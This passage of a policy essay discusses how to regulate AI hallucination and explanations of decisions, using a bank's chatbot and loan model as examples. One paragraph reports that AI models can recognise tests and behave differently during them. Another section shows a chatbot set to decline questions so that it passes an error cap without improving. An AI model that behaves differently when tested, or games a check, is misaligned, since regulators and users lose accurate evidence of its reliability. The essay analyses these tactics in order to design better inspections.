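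London's best evidence is that convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London concluded that preferring simple models to more accurate ones, without evidence that patients benefit, is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against that charge.

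Rich Caruana, a computer scientist, and several colleagues found that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Asthma patients in the hospital records did die less often, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide whom to send home, some of these patients could have died. Testing the network on more records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because its predictions were accurate. A trial in which doctors acted on the ratings might have revealed it, but only by harming patients. A person reading a simple model could spot the odd rule for asthma before the model was used.

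The other difficulty is that an AI system, unlike a drug, may change after approval. Marino and Lane point out that developers change their systems so often that a manual assessment may be out of date as soon as it ends. Even an unchanged model can fail in new conditions. A diagnostic model may do worse in a different hospital, and a loan model that a bank tested while unemployment was low may misjudge applicants in a recession. An approval for AI should therefore name the version and the use, and lapse when either changes. The bank would also need to retest its loan model on a schedule, because a recession wouldn't change the version or the use.

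With those conditions, the comparison works well for hallucination. A regulator could approve a chatbot for questions about lending policy because it made fewer mistakes than the bank's staff in a fair trial, even if nobody could explain the mistakes it did make. The comparison doesn't work for an applicant whom the bank refused. A patient mainly wants the medicine to work, but the applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake in her case, and she can't learn that from the model's average accuracy.

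### What regulators can enforce

A rule also needs somebody able to enforce it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) examines whether four common proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) are technically feasible and whether any part of government could run them. It finds serious problems with all four and warns against rushing into heavy regulation of AI as a whole.

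They are especially doubtful about making every AI system explain every prediction. Existing explanation methods work poorly on the most advanced models, experts disagree about which method to use, and the requirement might make models less accurate. These are good objections to a duty that covers everything from chess programs to chatbots, but they are much weaker against a duty to explain loan refusals. Lenders in Europe and America already have that duty, and a bank can meet it by choosing an interpretable model.

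Licensing would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, says this would need a dedicated agency and agreed tests, which could take years to set up, and that licensing might leave the market to a few rich companies. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that if developers can't eliminate hallucinations from their own models, a government certificate that a model is "safe" would offer false security at most.

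That criticism is fair if a regulator certifies a chatbot as "safe", but regulators can make narrower claims. Drug regulators license medicines without promising that there will be no side effects. An AI regulator could certify that a chatbot got 8 of 1,000 questions about a lender's policies wrong in November 2026. That would be true and useful to a bank, though it wouldn't cover the chatbot's medical advice.

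Auditing requires inspectors, and in 2024 Guha and colleagues thought no US agency was ready to do the work. They also doubted that private auditors would stay independent. The situation has improved a little for the most advanced models, which METR and the UK AI Security Institute now test, although METR still depends on companies for access. Hallucination is easier to audit than explainability. Artificial Analysis can measure a model's wrong answers just by asking it questions, but an inspector checking whether a bank's stated reasons for a decision are true has to be able to rerun the bank's model.

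Disclosure rules have the strongest defenders. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, an essay from October 2025, proposes starting with the reports that American companies already file for investors, which must reveal serious risks. It argues that the auditors, journalists and lawyers who keep most firms honest rely on these reports. Guha and colleagues had warned that disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect, and that an agency needs experts to check what it receives. A company can count and disclose its chatbot's wrong answers on an agreed test, but the first warning applies to a complete account of how the chatbot works, which the company doesn't have.

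Even Guha and colleagues want companies to report harmful incidents, much as drug makers report side effects. For the bank, this could mean telling a regulator whenever its chatbot misleads a customer about a loan.

### Designs that need no breakthrough

Lawmakers have several designs to choose from, and all of them work with present technology.

**Published test results.** An independent tester asks a chatbot a set of questions and publishes how many it gets right, gets wrong and declines to answer. The nearest formal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, though it covers catastrophic risks, not everyday mistakes. The main weakness is that the questions may not resemble what customers ask, so a chatbot that does well on medical trivia may still misstate the bank's debt cap.

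**Limits on particular uses.** A legislature can forbid a use that is too risky for now, as the EU has done with AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A similar rule for hallucination could forbid banks to let a chatbot state any lending rule it can't quote from the code, and one for explainability could forbid lenders to use opaque models in lending decisions. These limits are easy to understand, but they block good uses along with bad ones and can remain in force long after the technology has improved.

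Rules can require people to check what AI writes. California's rule 10.430, adopted in July 2025, requires any court that lets its staff use generative AI to have a policy making them take reasonable steps to verify AI-written material and correct hallucinations. This suits citations, because a clerk can look up a case and read it. But a clerk who has found 500 references in a row to be genuine will probably get bored and skim the next one. It would be better to let software check that each source exists, so that the clerk has time to check whether it supports the claim. Leading models now make most of their citation errors by citing sources that don't support the claim.

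Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties, such as testing for serious risks, on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari (2026) objects in *Beyond Training* that a model can also gain ability after training, for instance by reasoning for longer before it answers. A developer might then match a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations by using only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, and escape the extra duties.

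For hallucination, the amount of training is an even worse guide, because small models trained with less computing often make things up more than large ones. A threshold based on measured errors would be better. Suppose a bank must pass lending questions to its staff if its chatbot gets more than 1% of them wrong in an inspection. The inspector would need a large sample to limit the effect of chance. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.8% would fail about one inspection in five if each used 500 questions, but about one in 20 if each used 5,000.

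Legislators can write rules that expire unless renewed, as the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, has proposed for future AI rules. Utah's law requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI was due to expire in May 2025, and that year the legislature extended it to July 2027. An expiry date suits a rule about invented references, which models may soon rarely produce, better than a rule requiring explanations, because an applicant refused by a bank will need to know why however good the model becomes. The main weakness is that a useful rule can lapse because the legislature is too busy to renew it, and companies may delay complying in the hope that it will.

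A scheduled review keeps a rule in force while somebody checks whether it still makes sense. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the law's main definitions every year from 2027. But the department can only recommend changes, which legislators can ignore.

Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators prioritize holding companies accountable for results over checking whether they followed a procedure. By that standard, published test results are among the strongest of these designs, and human checking is the weakest if the law requires only a signature.

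### How to pass a hallucination test without improving

Companies have an incentive to meet any target in the cheapest way. Suppose a law limits a bank's chatbot to wrong answers on 2% of questions, and the current chatbot gets 5% wrong. The bank could pay for a better chatbot, or it could set the current one to decline whenever its answer is at all uncertain, or even to decline every question.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | At most 2% wrong? | At least 85% right? |
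|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present chatbot | 900 | 50 | 50 | No | Yes |
| Better chatbot | 930 | 15 | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| Present chatbot, very cautious | 500 | 10 | 490 | Yes | No |
| Chatbot that declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Yes | No |

The last three would all pass a cap on wrong answers alone. With a minimum for right answers as well, only the better chatbot would pass, which is the one the law was meant to encourage. But the minimum shouldn't be too high, or it will push the chatbot back towards guessing.

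Two measures still aren't enough if the bank chooses the questions. It could add 2,000 easy ones, such as when its branches open, and the chatbot would get them all right. The present chatbot would then answer 2,900 of 3,000 questions correctly (97%) and 50 wrongly (1.7%), so it would pass both parts of the test without any improvement. Somebody else therefore has to pick the questions, preferably from those that customers ask, and keep them secret until the test.

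Companies can cheat on official tests. Johnson describes how Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to apply their full emission controls only under the exact conditions of the official test. An AI model might behave differently during a test even if its developer did not intend it to, because models can learn to recognise tests by themselves, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An inspector can reduce the risk by mixing test questions with those of ordinary customers, so that neither the bank nor the model can distinguish the two.

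### How to explain a decision without telling the truth

A duty to explain is even easier to game. Suppose a law requires the bank to give every refused applicant a reason in plain language, and the regulator checks only that each letter contains one. The cheapest way to comply is to have a language model generate a plausible reason from the application. If an applicant's debts are 45% of her income, the letter might give that as the reason. Her debts are high, so the letter looks right to her, the bank and the regulator. But the loan model lowered her score because of her postcode and would have refused her even if she had no debts.

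The bank's letter could give a false explanation without anyone lying, because a language model's explanation can be plausible without being true, as Reed and colleagues note. Even with good intentions, the bank could make the problem worse by keeping whichever style of letter drew the fewest complaints.

The law should require that the reason given for a decision pass a test. An inspector could take the applications behind 100 refusal letters, change only the factor cited in each letter, and run them through the loan model again. If 30 applicants were still just as likely to be refused, the bank would have to correct their letters and reconsider their applications.

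The inspector, not the bank, must decide how far to change each factor. Almost any model will approve an applicant whose income rises to £1 million, so a bank that chose the change could blame low income in every letter and always pass. A fairer test would raise the applicant's income only to the average among people who just qualified. The inspector should also vary factors the letters don't mention, such as postcode, because a letter can give one true reason and leave out a more important one. If the bank uses a readable points score, the inspector can skip these experiments and compare each letter with the points table.
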